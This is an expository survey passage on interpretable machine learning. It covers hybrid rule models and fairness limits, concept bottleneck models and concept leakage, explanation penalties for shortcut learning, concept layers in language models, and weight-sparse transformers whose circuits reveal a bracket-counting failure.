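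Models of similar accuracy could also differ in how they handled the same person, with some using a rule and others using the black box. Again, this was most common when the rules and the black box each handled many cases. The data didn't require a black box for these people, because a similarly accurate model would have used a rule.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed both versions of HybridCORELS to reject any set of rules with a disparity between groups above 5 points on the training data. Disparities on the test data fell substantially, while accuracy stayed about the same and the number of rules rose only slightly. Even a limit of 1 point, which they tried for gender on COMPAS, caused no substantial loss of accuracy. But limiting the disparity did little to reduce the arbitrary treatment of individuals.

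Tightening the limit often made the predictions themselves more equal as well, though not in every setting. On COMPAS, this happened for gender in the version that trains the black box first, among models whose rules handled most cases. When the limit dropped from 25 points to 5, the average gap between men and women in the share of reoffenders correctly identified fell from about 25 points to about 18, and the gap in the share of people predicted to reoffend fell from about 22 points to about 16.

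Whether low coverage harms a group depends on the alternative. A pure black box has no disparity in coverage because it gives nobody a readable decision. Replacing it with a hybrid gives some people an explanation and takes none away, even if some groups benefit more than others. Replacing a rule list that covers everyone with a hybrid takes explanations away from some people, but they may get more accurate predictions, since accuracy typically falls as the rules handle more cases. A defendant sent to the random forest could therefore be better off if the main risk is a wrong prediction, but worse off if the main risk is an error in the record that only a readable rule would help expose.

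## Concept bottleneck models and hidden shortcuts

Rule lists and additive models need inputs that already mean something to a person, such as age or prior arrests. Images don't provide such inputs, because nobody can make sense of a rule about single pixels. A *concept bottleneck model* deals with this by first predicting concepts that people have named, such as "black wings", and then predicting the label from those concepts alone. A radiologist using such a model can see which findings led to a diagnosis, correct a finding that looks wrong, and get a new prediction.

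### Two losses and three ways to train

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes the model as f(g(x)). The concept predictor g turns the image x into concept scores, and the label predictor f turns those scores into a prediction. Each training example has true concepts and a true label. The concept loss L_C measures how far the scores are from the true concepts, and the label loss L_Y measures how far the prediction is from the true label.

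*Independent* training fits the two parts separately, and f learns from the true concepts. In use, f receives predicted scores instead, which it never saw in training. *Sequential* training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g produces. *Joint* training fits both parts at once by minimising

L_Y + λL_C.

With λ near zero, joint training produces an ordinary network, and as λ grows, it approaches sequential training. Only joint training lets the label loss change the concept scores.

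Koh and colleagues tested all three on knee X-rays and bird photographs. The X-ray task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs. Joint and sequential models had a typical error of 0.418 grades, slightly lower than a standard network's 0.441. A sequential model trained on a quarter of the X-rays did about as well as a standard network trained on all of them.

They also analysed a simple linear case that suggests why concepts can help. Suppose there are d inputs and k concepts, the concepts contain everything relevant to the label, and the noise in the label and the concepts has variance σ_Y² and σ_C². With plenty of data, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

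(kσ_Y²/d + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts and concept noise a tenth as large as label noise, the ratio is at most 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, it is at most about 0.5. Carefully measured concepts therefore make training more efficient, provided they cover what matters.

### Swapping the backgrounds

The bird task uses CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts. To test whether models relied on backgrounds, Koh and colleagues cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new scene. In training, each species had its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they reassigned the backgrounds, so the robins might all appear on grass. The table shows the share of birds that each kind of model misidentified in the original photographs and in the swapped-background experiment, for which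 they trained new models.

| Model | Error on original photographs | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

After the swap, the bottleneck models' error rates were 13 to 15 percentage points lower than the standard model's. Two standard deviations across training runs was less than 2 points for every model, so variation between runs doesn't explain the difference. Koh and colleagues attribute it to each concept being shared by many species. Black-winged birds appear against many backgrounds in training, so the background is a weaker clue to "black wings" than to the species.

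This is good evidence that the constraint changed what the models relied on, and for the better. It doesn't show that the models were equally accurate before the backgrounds were swapped, because the reported errors on pasted birds are all from after the swap. The standard model was probably more accurate while each species kept its own background, since it could use the background as well as the bird.

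The bottleneck models could also still use the shortcut. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, so a network that recognised the place could predict the species and therefore all 112 concepts. The concept predictors got about 7% of concepts wrong after the swap, compared with about 3% on the original photographs. Some may have partly learned to use the background, although the pasted birds may just be harder to recognise. Koh and colleagues caution that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily make a model more robust.

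### How a concept score can hide a background

Concept scores are usually graded, and their exact values can carry information beyond the named concept, which is called *leakage*. Suppose a model must tell crows from ravens using a single concept, "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so a score that reflects only wing color can't separate them. But in the training photographs, the crows are in fields and the ravens are in mountains. Joint training could produce the following scores, with a label predictor that classifies any bird scoring above 0.85 as a crow.

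| Photograph | Score for "black wings" | Concept correct? | Predicted species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow in a field | 0.95 | Yes | Crow |
| Raven in mountains | 0.75 | Yes | Raven |
| Crow in mountains | 0.75 | Yes | Raven |
| Raven in a field | 0.95 | Yes | Crow |

The first two rows are like the training data, and the model gets both right. In the last two, the backgrounds are swapped, and the model gets both wrong. Its concept accuracy is 100% in all four rows, because every score is above 0.5 and every bird has black wings. Checking concept accuracy therefore doesn't reveal the background's influence.

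The two losses show why joint training would settle on these scores. With cross-entropy, the concept loss is 0.051 if every bird scores 0.95 and averages 0.169 with the scores in the first two rows, so the leak adds 0.118. The leak also reduces the label loss from 0.693, the loss from guessing, to almost zero if the label predictor separates the two scores sharply. The total loss falls if 0.118λ is less than 0.693, or λ is below about 5.9. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for the birds.

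Leakage also interferes with corrections. If an expert looks at the raven in the mountains, confirms that its wings are black and raises the score to 0.95, the prediction changes from raven to crow. Koh and colleagues saw something similar with knee X-rays. When they trained a joint model with a λ of 0.01, replacing its scores with the true concepts made its predictions slightly worse, although correcting just two concepts usually reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

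Sequential training doesn't push label information into the scores, but the label predictor can still exploit any they happen to contain. For example, if the concept predictor gives less confident scores for wings in mountain light, the label predictor can use that difference. Independent training fits the label predictor only to true concept values, so it can't learn a special meaning for an intermediate score such as 0.75. Under all three training methods, the concept predictor can still use the background to predict whether the wings are black.

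Two studies from 2021 drew attention to these problems. According to Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that graded scores can encode information about the label that yes-or-no concepts don't contain. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) used the same two tasks as Koh and found, as Saralajew and colleagues recount, that jointly trained models encode information about the label beyond the concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a photograph influenced each concept, and for concepts such as wing pattern and leg colour, the maps covered the whole bird. These maps were a few examples rather than a measurement, and Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on λ.

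Rounding the scores to yes or no would stop the leak in the crow example. It doesn't help when every species has its own fixed pattern of concepts, as in the usual version of CUB. Eight yes-or-no concepts are enough to tell 200 species apart, and CUB has 112. A network can recognise the species by any means, then output that species' pattern and get every concept right without detecting any of them.

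### Where the accuracy of bird models comes from

Saralajew and his co-authors measured how much concept bottleneck models infer concepts from a bird's species rather than from what the photograph shows. Koh and colleagues had set the concept labels by majority vote within each species, so if most photographs of a species showed black wings, every bird of that species was labelled black-winged. These labels agree with what annotators saw in the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model that predicted only the concepts visible in each photograph would therefore match about 82% of the labels. A joint bottleneck matched 94.8%, so it must often have inferred concepts from the species.

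They also trained classifiers on the annotators' answers for each photograph, without the image. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, while the joint bottleneck identified 72.6%. The annotations are noisy, since only one person labelled each photograph, and yes-or-no answers can't record differences of degree that an image shows. Even so, the named concepts seem to account for only part of the model's accuracy.

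Some information bypasses the concept scores, so a person who reads only the scores misses part of what the model uses. A *concept embedding model* represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score, and the label predictor uses the whole list. Such a model identified 76.9% of the birds, but a simple classifier given only its concept scores identified 69.7%. When the researchers trained the model on the labels for individual photographs, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%.

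Much of the rest comes through the scores themselves. Saralajew and colleagues restricted a concept predictor to patches of 33 by 33 pixels so that it couldn't use the bird as a whole. Its concept accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.4%, but the share of species that a simple classifier could identify from its scores fell from 72.1% to 42.8%. They caution that changing the network may have changed more than the patch size. When they added the label loss, so that the network trained jointly on concepts and species, the share rose to 55.0% and concept accuracy dropped to 70.6%.

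Small patches didn't guarantee that the model used the right part of the image. For concepts about the head, the patch with the highest score was near the head 80% of the time. For concepts about the body, it was near the body only 18% of the time, because the model mostly used the head to predict those too. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% and 46%, so the labels cause much of the problem, rather than the architecture. If every photograph of a species is labelled "striped wings", the model can reliably predict that label from the species' head.

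A further test blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring a random area lowered it by about half as much. Yet blurring the right part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the model was using that part even though the concept's score barely changed.

Majority voting may also harm minorities within a class. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses the procedure because it improves overall performance, but warns that it can make models less fair in some cases. Suppose 60% of the photographs of a species show males with red wings and the rest show brown females. Majority voting labels every female as red-winged, and training then penalises a concept predictor for correctly predicting a female's wing colour.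 Applied to patients, the same procedure would assign the majority's symptoms to everyone with a disease. The audit doesn't break down errors by sex, so this harm is plausible but unmeasured.

The audit compares concept models only with each other, so it doesn't show that they rely on spurious features more than standard networks do. Standard networks can rely on such features heavily. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, studied an unconstrained image classifier that recognised all 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl. When the pictures also contained firemen, it recognised 5.3% and classified 93.4% as fire trucks. Păduraru and colleagues add that concept models don't solve this problem, because the concept layer can also learn spurious features.

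Using the head to identify a bird is also a good method. Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be useful when the list of concepts is incomplete, and CUB's list is. The harm in those cases is that someone who reads "striped wings" may wrongly believe that the model looked at the wings. The predictions get worse only when the hidden clue stops working, as the background does for the crows and ravens.

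### Removing a concept

One advantage of named concepts is that people can spot an unwanted one and delete it. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested whether this works, using two models that find their own concepts without concept labels. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts, each represented by a set of similar image patches. Post-hoc CBM uses 10 to 30 concepts described in words, such as "beach", and scores them with an existing model that relates images to text.

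Their method, CBDebug, starts with a person marking the spurious concepts, which it removes. It then uses the model's own scores for those concepts to estimate how strongly each appears in every training image. Next, it weights the images so that the marked concepts no longer predict the label. An image with label y and concept scores v gets the weight

p(v)p(y) / p(v, y),

which is how common the combination would be if concepts and labels were unrelated, divided by how common it is. In practice, the method estimates this ratio by training a classifier to tell the real data from a copy with shuffled labels. Suppose half the birds are water birds, half the backgrounds are water, and the two match in 95% of the images. A water bird on water then gets a weight of 0.25/0.475, or about 0.5, and a water bird on land gets 0.25/0.025, or 10. The method also blends pictures of the unwanted concepts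 into images with low weights, and finally retrains the model.

Six people each ran the procedure on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The table shows average and worst-group accuracy.

| Version | PIP-Net, average | PIP-Net, worst group | Post-hoc CBM, average | Post-hoc CBM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3% | 71.9% | 63.5% | 25.8% |
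| Concepts removed | 92.6% | 74.4% | 61.2% | 13.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 92.4% | 72.5% | 66.9% | 33.2% |
| CBDebug, weighting only | 93.2% | 74.2% | 80.0% | 55.6% |
| CBDebug, full method | 93.7% | 79.4% | 73.6% | 51.9% |

Removal alone improved PIP-Net by only 2.5 points, about one standard deviation. It roughly halved Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy, but the average drop is uncertain because results varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points. The result was clearer when a language model chose the concepts to remove. Worst-group accuracy then fell to 2.5%, with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points over three training runs. Average accuracy was 64.6%, close to the original 63.5%, but this is partly luck because it varied by 20.7 points between runs.

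Enouen and Galhotra suggest that removing concepts hurts Post-hoc CBM because it has so few. The original model relied on the background concepts "beach", "harbor", "lake" and "forest" and made little use of the bird, so it had little left to work with once they were removed. The remaining concepts can also carry some of the same information as the removed ones. Ordinary retraining doesn't fix this, because the shortcut still helps predict the labels in the training data. After removal and ordinary retraining, "water" and "bamboo" were among the model's top concepts, whereas after CBDebug the top five for each type of bird all described the bird.

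On the CelebA face photographs, CBDebug raised Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered its average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. On Waterbirds, weighting alone worked slightly better for Post-hoc CBM than the full method, though the difference was within a wide margin of error.

Weighting can help a black box as well as a readable model, but it normally requires someone to label the background of every image. With a concept layer, a person only has to mark "beach" in a list of concepts, and the model's scores supply the labels. This makes interpretability useful, provided that whoever deletes the concept also retrains the model and measures errors by group. Without those steps, deleting "beach" may make the model less accurate on birds in unusual places, even though the list of concepts looks better.

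The main results compare concept models only with edited versions of themselves. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% on Waterbirds, between PIP-Net's 71.9% and Post-hoc CBM's 25.8%. The models use different underlying networks, so the comparison isn't matched, but it gives no reason to think that concept models as a group are worse or better than black boxes.

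### A language model with a concept layer

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, applied the idea to text with Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the company used other language models to derive a library of 33,732 concepts from millions of documents and to label the training text with them. Just before Steerling predicts a word, a concept layer splits its internal state h into three parts:

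h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder.

The known concepts come from the library. There are about three times as many unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels in order to capture what the library misses. The score for each possible word is a sum over the three parts, so a user can see exactly how much each concept added to it.

The split leaves room for hidden information. By Guide Labs' measure, the concepts account for 87.6% of the word scores, and the remainder accounts for the rest. But this figure combines known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much comes from concepts that a person named in advance. Guide Labs discusses leakage and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. To prevent it, the company fed the true concept labels into the layer early in training, in place of the model's own scores, much as independent training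 does. It phased this out later because the model has no true labels when it is in use. After that, the model's word predictions depended on its own concept scores, and only the concept loss kept those scores matched to the concepts they were named after.

Guide Labs also penalised overlap between the known and unknown concepts, but the penalty detects only linear relationships. When the company trained the model to follow instructions, the overlap nearly doubled, from 1.55 to 2.86 on the company's measure. If a user suppresses a known concept about gender, unknown concepts may therefore still supply some of the same information, as "water" did for "beach".

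Guide Labs says that the concept layer imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale up. It trained pairs of small models, with and without the layer, on the same data and with a range of computing budgets. Loss fell slightly faster with more computing in the models that had the layer. Guide Labs thinks this is partly because the concept library holds back the smallest models, where it makes up about 89% of the parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling. The evidence supports the claim over the range tested. There is no full-size model without the layer for comparison, and Steerling's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 extrapolated from the small models.

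On seven benchmarks, the base version of Steerling averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size, which Guide Labs says used 2 to 16 times as much computing, averaged 57.8%, with individual models ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%. The company bases its statement that Steerling is within about 10% of its peers on these averages. The instruction-following version is further behind, averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five peers. The peers were also trained on different data, so neither gap measures how much the concept layer lowers scores.

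Guide Labs claims that its fixed library narrows the Rashomon set but doesn't measure this. Doing so would require training several copies of the model and checking whether they rely on the same concepts for the same text. Two copies could share the library and still differ in how much "nursing" raises the score for "she".

Guide Labs also doesn't test whether adding the concept layer changes a model's bias or its reliance on spurious features. It compares its small models with and without the layer only on loss. These models would suit such a test well, since they share their data and differ only in the layer. Researchers could train each from several seeds, choose pairs with equal loss and compare their gender stereotypes about professions, as D'Amour and colleagues did for copies of BERT.

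## Training penalties on a model's explanations

Concept models build the readable part into the architecture. Another approach keeps an ordinary neural network and adds a penalty to its training loss when explanations of its predictions look wrong. Its users hope that a model with better-looking explanations also relies on better evidence.

### A penalty on input gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used input gradients as explanations. The gradient for a pixel measures how fast the model's output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter, so a large gradient suggests that the model relies on that pixel. A person marks the inputs that shouldn't matter, and training then minimises

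Σ_n −log(q_n) + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd g_nd)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i².

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where q_n is the probability the model gives to the correct label of example n. In the second term, A_nd is 1 if the person marked input d of example n as irrelevant and 0 if not, and g_nd is the gradient of the model's log probabilities, summed over all classes, with respect to that input. This term therefore penalizes the model only for responding to marked inputs, and the penalty grows with the strength of the response. The third term is a standard penalty on large weights θ_i.

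Ross and colleagues shrank gradients at irrelevant inputs instead of enlarging them at relevant ones, because a confident model can have small gradients even at the pixels it relies on. Tuning λ₁ on validation accuracy can favour a model that uses the shortcut, so they recommend raising it until the first two terms of the loss are about equally large. If λ₁ is far too high, the network does no better than guessing.

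### Two rules and a decoy

The cleanest test used tiny color images that either of two rules could classify perfectly. In one class, the four corner pixels matched and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all differed. In the other class, neither condition held. The network learned the corner rule every time the researchers restarted training with a new random seed. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, the penalty made it learn the top-row rule instead. Marking 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, was enough if every training batch included marked images. The top-row rule took more data to learn, so the two models were equally accurate only when data were plentiful.

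Those two rules are equally good, but in the best-known experiment one rule is clearly better than the other. Ross and colleagues put a small gray swatch in a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The swatch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. On the same digits without swatches, it had scored 98% in training and 96% in testing. When the researchers marked the swatches and applied the penalty, test accuracy returned to about 96%.

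A network that ignores the swatches should score about 96% whether or not they are informative. One that uses them could score a few points higher on new images where the shade still predicts the digit. The two models are therefore close in accuracy there, though not tied, and the penalised one is far better when the shade no longer predicts the digit. This is an early result from a small network, and the researchers knew exactly where the shortcut was because they had added it.

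They also tried the method without having a person mark the inputs. They trained a network, marked the inputs that had the largest gradients, and trained another network to avoid those inputs. On the decoy digits, the second network already recovered the 96% accuracy, although later networks sometimes relied on the swatches again. The procedure produces several accurate models that rely on different inputs, and someone still has to decide which model relies on the right ones.

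### What the penalty can miss

That decision depends on the task as well as the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the background is a shortcut if a model should classify birds by their appearance. If the task were to classify them by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's appearance would be spurious. A penalty can't determine which feature is relevant, so if the person marks a genuine feature by mistake, the same method moves training towards a worse model.

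The marks must also cover the whole shortcut. Suppose each training image has a label y of +1 or −1 and a scanner tag, also coded +1 or −1, that matches y in 90% of the images. The tag appears twice in every image, as identical features s₁ and s₂. A linear model gives each image the score w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ and predicts the score's sign. Only the sum of the weights affects the score, and squared error is lowest when that sum is 0.8. Training that starts with both weights at zero sets each to 0.4.

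Suppose someone marks s₁ as irrelevant but overlooks s₂. In a linear model, the gradient for an input is its weight, so the penalty is λw₁². Training can remove this penalty without increasing the prediction error by moving all the weight to the other copy, s₂.

| | Weight on s₁ | Weight on s₂ | Score when the mark is +1 | Errors in training | Errors if the mark becomes random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
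| No penalty | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 10% | 50% |
| Penalty on s₁ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% | 50% |

The explanation no longer shows reliance on s₁, but every prediction is unchanged, much as when an additive model's other variables absorb the effect of race. The two models would differ only on images where the copies disagree. Marking both copies would shrink both weights, but this model would still predict the sign of the scanner mark because it has no other feature to use. A penalty can improve predictions only if the data also contain a genuine feature that the model can learn.

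Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analysed penalties on the weights of linear models, where the weights are also the gradients. The lasso may keep a shortcut and drop a genuine feature that is perfectly correlated with it. A penalty on squared weights shrinks the weights of both. In their simulations, most penalties failed when the shortcut was correlated with genuine features that nobody had identified in advance. The exception was a penalty 1,000 times heavier on the shortcut than on the other features, which the researchers could set because they knew which feature was the shortcut.

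Finally, the penalty works only if the gradient reflects what the model uses. Suppose a swatch is either black (0) or white (1), and the model's log odds rise from −3 to 3 as the brightness goes from 0.4 to 0.6 but are flat everywhere else. The gradient is zero at every training image, so the penalty is zero too, even though changing the swatch from black to white raises the predicted probability from 5% to 95%.

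Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by penalising the largest gradient within a chosen distance of each training image, varying only the marked inputs. If that gradient is at most δ, moving the marked inputs by a distance r within the range can change the output by at most δr. In the swatch example, a search that reached a brightness of 0.5 would find a gradient of 30. Finding the exact maximum is too hard for large networks, so they approximate it, for instance by sampling random points. They report about 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods, and the method worked when only a fifth of the training examples were marked. The method still can't detect a shortcut that nobody marked.

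### Better explanations without much better predictions

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether penalties that improve explanations also change what models do. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a colored square in a corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the type of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They trained two kinds of network, with five random seeds for each penalty strength, and tested them on images where the shortcut was assigned at random.

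Two of the penalties acted on the gradients, either by discouraging large ones outside the clothing or by rewarding a match with its outline. On average, they raised the share of the explanation that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra copies of the images with everything except the clothing blanked out raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller improvements in the explanations. It worked best for the square and for strongly misleading backgrounds, and less well for the tint, which also covers the clothing.

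These gains may be slightly overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each penalty's strength using accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts. Explanations based on gradients, which the penalties target, improved more than explanations from methods that hide parts of an image and record how the prediction changes. In one case, combining penalties with altered images made a network more accurate and moved its explanations towards the clothing, but the explanations became worse at identifying which pixels affected its predictions. The researchers conclude that training had changed the network's explanations more than its behaviour.

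The penalties therefore did little to improve the models, but they could lead a reviewer to trust the models too much. Dembinsky and colleagues also cite evidence that developers can make a model's explanations look clean while the model still depends on a shortcut.

### Correcting models that already use a shortcut

Penalties did much better in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which compared five ways of correcting image classifiers that had already learned a shortcut. Three of them use explanations:

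- RR-ClArC is a relative of Ross's penalty. It compares images with and without the shortcut to find the direction in which the shortcut moves the activations of an internal layer, then penalises gradients along that direction.
- P-ClArC estimates the same direction and removes it from the activations.
- CFKD alters each image until the model's prediction changes, then asks an expert whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

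The other two methods don't use explanations. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses, and DFR retrains the last layer on a small sample with equal numbers from each group.

The five tasks, with each shortcut in parentheses, were to judge the brightness of a square (the brightness of the background), detect smiling (the opacity of a watermark), blond hair (gender) and tumors in tissue (a hospital's color cast), and judge the maturity of ovarian follicles (their size). The first four tasks each had two versions, one with the shortcut skewed in both classes and one with it skewed in only one. Each of these training sets had 800 images. In each skewed class, the minority group that went against the shortcut had only eight images, or 2% of the class. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with true group labels given to the methods that need them.

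| Task and skewed classes | Before | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | CFKD | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, both | 1.8% | 53.6% | 37.3% | 88.3% | 50.3% | 4.8% |
| Square, one | 12.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% | 78.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Smiling, both | 7.3% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 51.2% | 4.8% | 34.1% |
| Smiling, one | 1.0% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 84.4% | 42.7% | 1.5% |
| Blond hair, both | 38.2% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 52.1% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
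| Blond hair, one | 40.6% | 66.1% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| Tumors, both | 9.2% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 45.9% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Tumors, one | 42.1% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 36.2% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

RR-ClArC improved worst-group accuracy in all nine cases and raised the average from 22% to 61%. CFKD raised the average to 63% but made one model worse. The results don't include overall accuracy on data where the shortcut still works, so most of these comparisons aren't matched for accuracy. But for the square, plots of the models' decisions show that RR-ClArC corrected many minority images without losing accuracy on the majority.

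RR-ClArC also raised accuracy averaged over the groups by 14 points, far more than the 1.6 points Dembinsky and colleagues found for penalties. This is probably in part because it used labels showing which images contained the shortcut, whereas their penalties used only the outline of the clothing. The shortcuts were also stronger, so there was more to correct.

The researchers corrected only one starting model per dataset, so chance could account for many of the differences between methods. They repeated the experiment with group labels from a program that clusters images by their explanations. In the first version of the square task, these labels were almost perfect, so their quality can't explain why RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy was 75.2% instead of 53.6%. The validation set contained only two images from each minority group, which made it hard to tell which corrected model was best.

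For harder tasks, the clustering often failed. It produced usable labels in only five of the nine cases, and usually only after a person sorted the clusters by hand. RR-ClArC depended heavily on these labels. With them, its worst-group accuracy fell from 54.9% to 34.7% on tumors and from 66.7% to 45.8% on follicles, which left both models worse than before correction. In the first version of the smiling task, it fell from 32.6% to 12.6%. One training run had produced a much better model for that task, but the mislabeled validation images led the researchers to choose a poor one.

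CFKD doesn't need group labels, but an expert would have to judge about 4,000 altered images for each dataset of 1,000. The researchers used a second model as the expert and trained it on data without the shortcut, which someone with only the biased data couldn't do.

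## Neural networks with most weights set to zero

Concept layers and explanation penalties leave most of a neural network as hard to read as before. *Weight sparsity* is an attempt to make the whole network readable by setting most of its connection weights to zero. In an ordinary, or *dense*, network, each neuron has thousands of connections and usually takes part in many unrelated computations. A person can follow a neuron's connections one by one if there are only a few. Weight sparsity differs from the feature sparsity of additive models because a weight-sparse network can still use every input.

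### Training with one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models this way at OpenAI, using Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

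They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of internal parts, called a *circuit*, that could keep the loss at 0.15 while all other parts were frozen at their average values. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections. Freezing the circuits and leaving everything else intact badly damaged performance, which is evidence that the models use them.

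The main comparison was between a sparse and a dense model with about the same overall performance, measured by pretraining loss (the average error in predicting the next piece of text). The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, but the comparison included only one model of each kind.

If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues offset this by making the network wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights, which made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the team doesn't expect them ever to match the most capable models. They hope to learn from sparse models how dense ones work. That plan depends on the two kinds of model behaving alike, including in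 their mistakes.

### A shared failure at counting brackets

One of the 20 tasks is to close a Python list. A flat list ends with one closing bracket, and a list inside another list ends with two. Gao and colleagues worked out by hand how a sparse model decides:

1. Each opening bracket switches on a signal that works as a bracket detector.
2. An *attention head*, a component that combines information from earlier in the text, averages this signal over everything the model has read so far. The model uses the average as a measure of how deeply the list is nested.
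3. A second attention head compares the average with a threshold. If the average is higher, the model predicts two closing brackets.

The model's weakness is that it uses an average where it needs a count. The table shows the consequences in a simplified version with a threshold of 0.03. A token is a word or symbol in the code.

| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted ending | Correct ending |
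|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 40 | 0.025 | One bracket | One bracket |
| Nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.050 | Two brackets | Two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 100 | 0.020 | One bracket | Two brackets |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 40 | 0.050 | Two brackets | One bracket |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the real model. Unmatched brackets in a comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets. When a nested list was very long, the average became too diluted and the model closed the list with one bracket.

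Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, so in this case the interpretability constraint revealed an existing failure rather than selecting a model with a new one. The failure would have been much harder to find from the dense models' own weights. Both dense and sparse models probably fail because the weights an attention head gives to the tokens it reads can never add up to more than 1, which makes averaging easier than counting. The dense models could still be miscounting in some other way.

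This is one failure on one task, and the method used to find it favours failures that sparse and dense models share. Gao and colleagues started from a weakness in the sparse model and checked whether dense models had it too. That procedure can't find mistakes that only dense models make, or mistakes in parts of the sparse model that nobody has interpreted. They interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day's work each.

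### Comparing sparse and dense twins

In one broader comparison, Gao and colleagues measured the loss of sparse and dense models on individual tokens. The two were correlated about as strongly as the losses of two dense models trained from different seeds, so by this measure, making a model sparse changes which tokens are hard to predict no more than changing the seed does.

However, a correlation across all tokens gives little information about rare cases, just as overall accuracy gives little information about a small group. If one kind of token makes up 0.1% of the text, its loss could rise by 2 while the average loss rises by only 0.002, and the correlation might hardly change.

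Nobody seems to have published a comparison of bias or rare-case errors between matched sparse and dense models. The closest follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), compares how readable they are. It sets single weights to zero, records where the predictions change, has a language model write a short rule describing those places, and tests each rule on new text. About 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao's sparse model had a rule that held up reliably. In a pair of models with the same architecture trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparsity makes the weights much easier to describe, but most of the non-zero weights still have no short description, so an unwanted association could easily be among them.

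A test for gender stereotypes about jobs would work well on that pair of story models and on the small models that Guide Labs trained with and without a concept layer.

Gao and colleagues offer another way to check whether twins work alike. They trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, linear maps that translate between its internal signals and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. Researchers could do the same with a signal for gender, if they found one.

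### What pruning does to small groups

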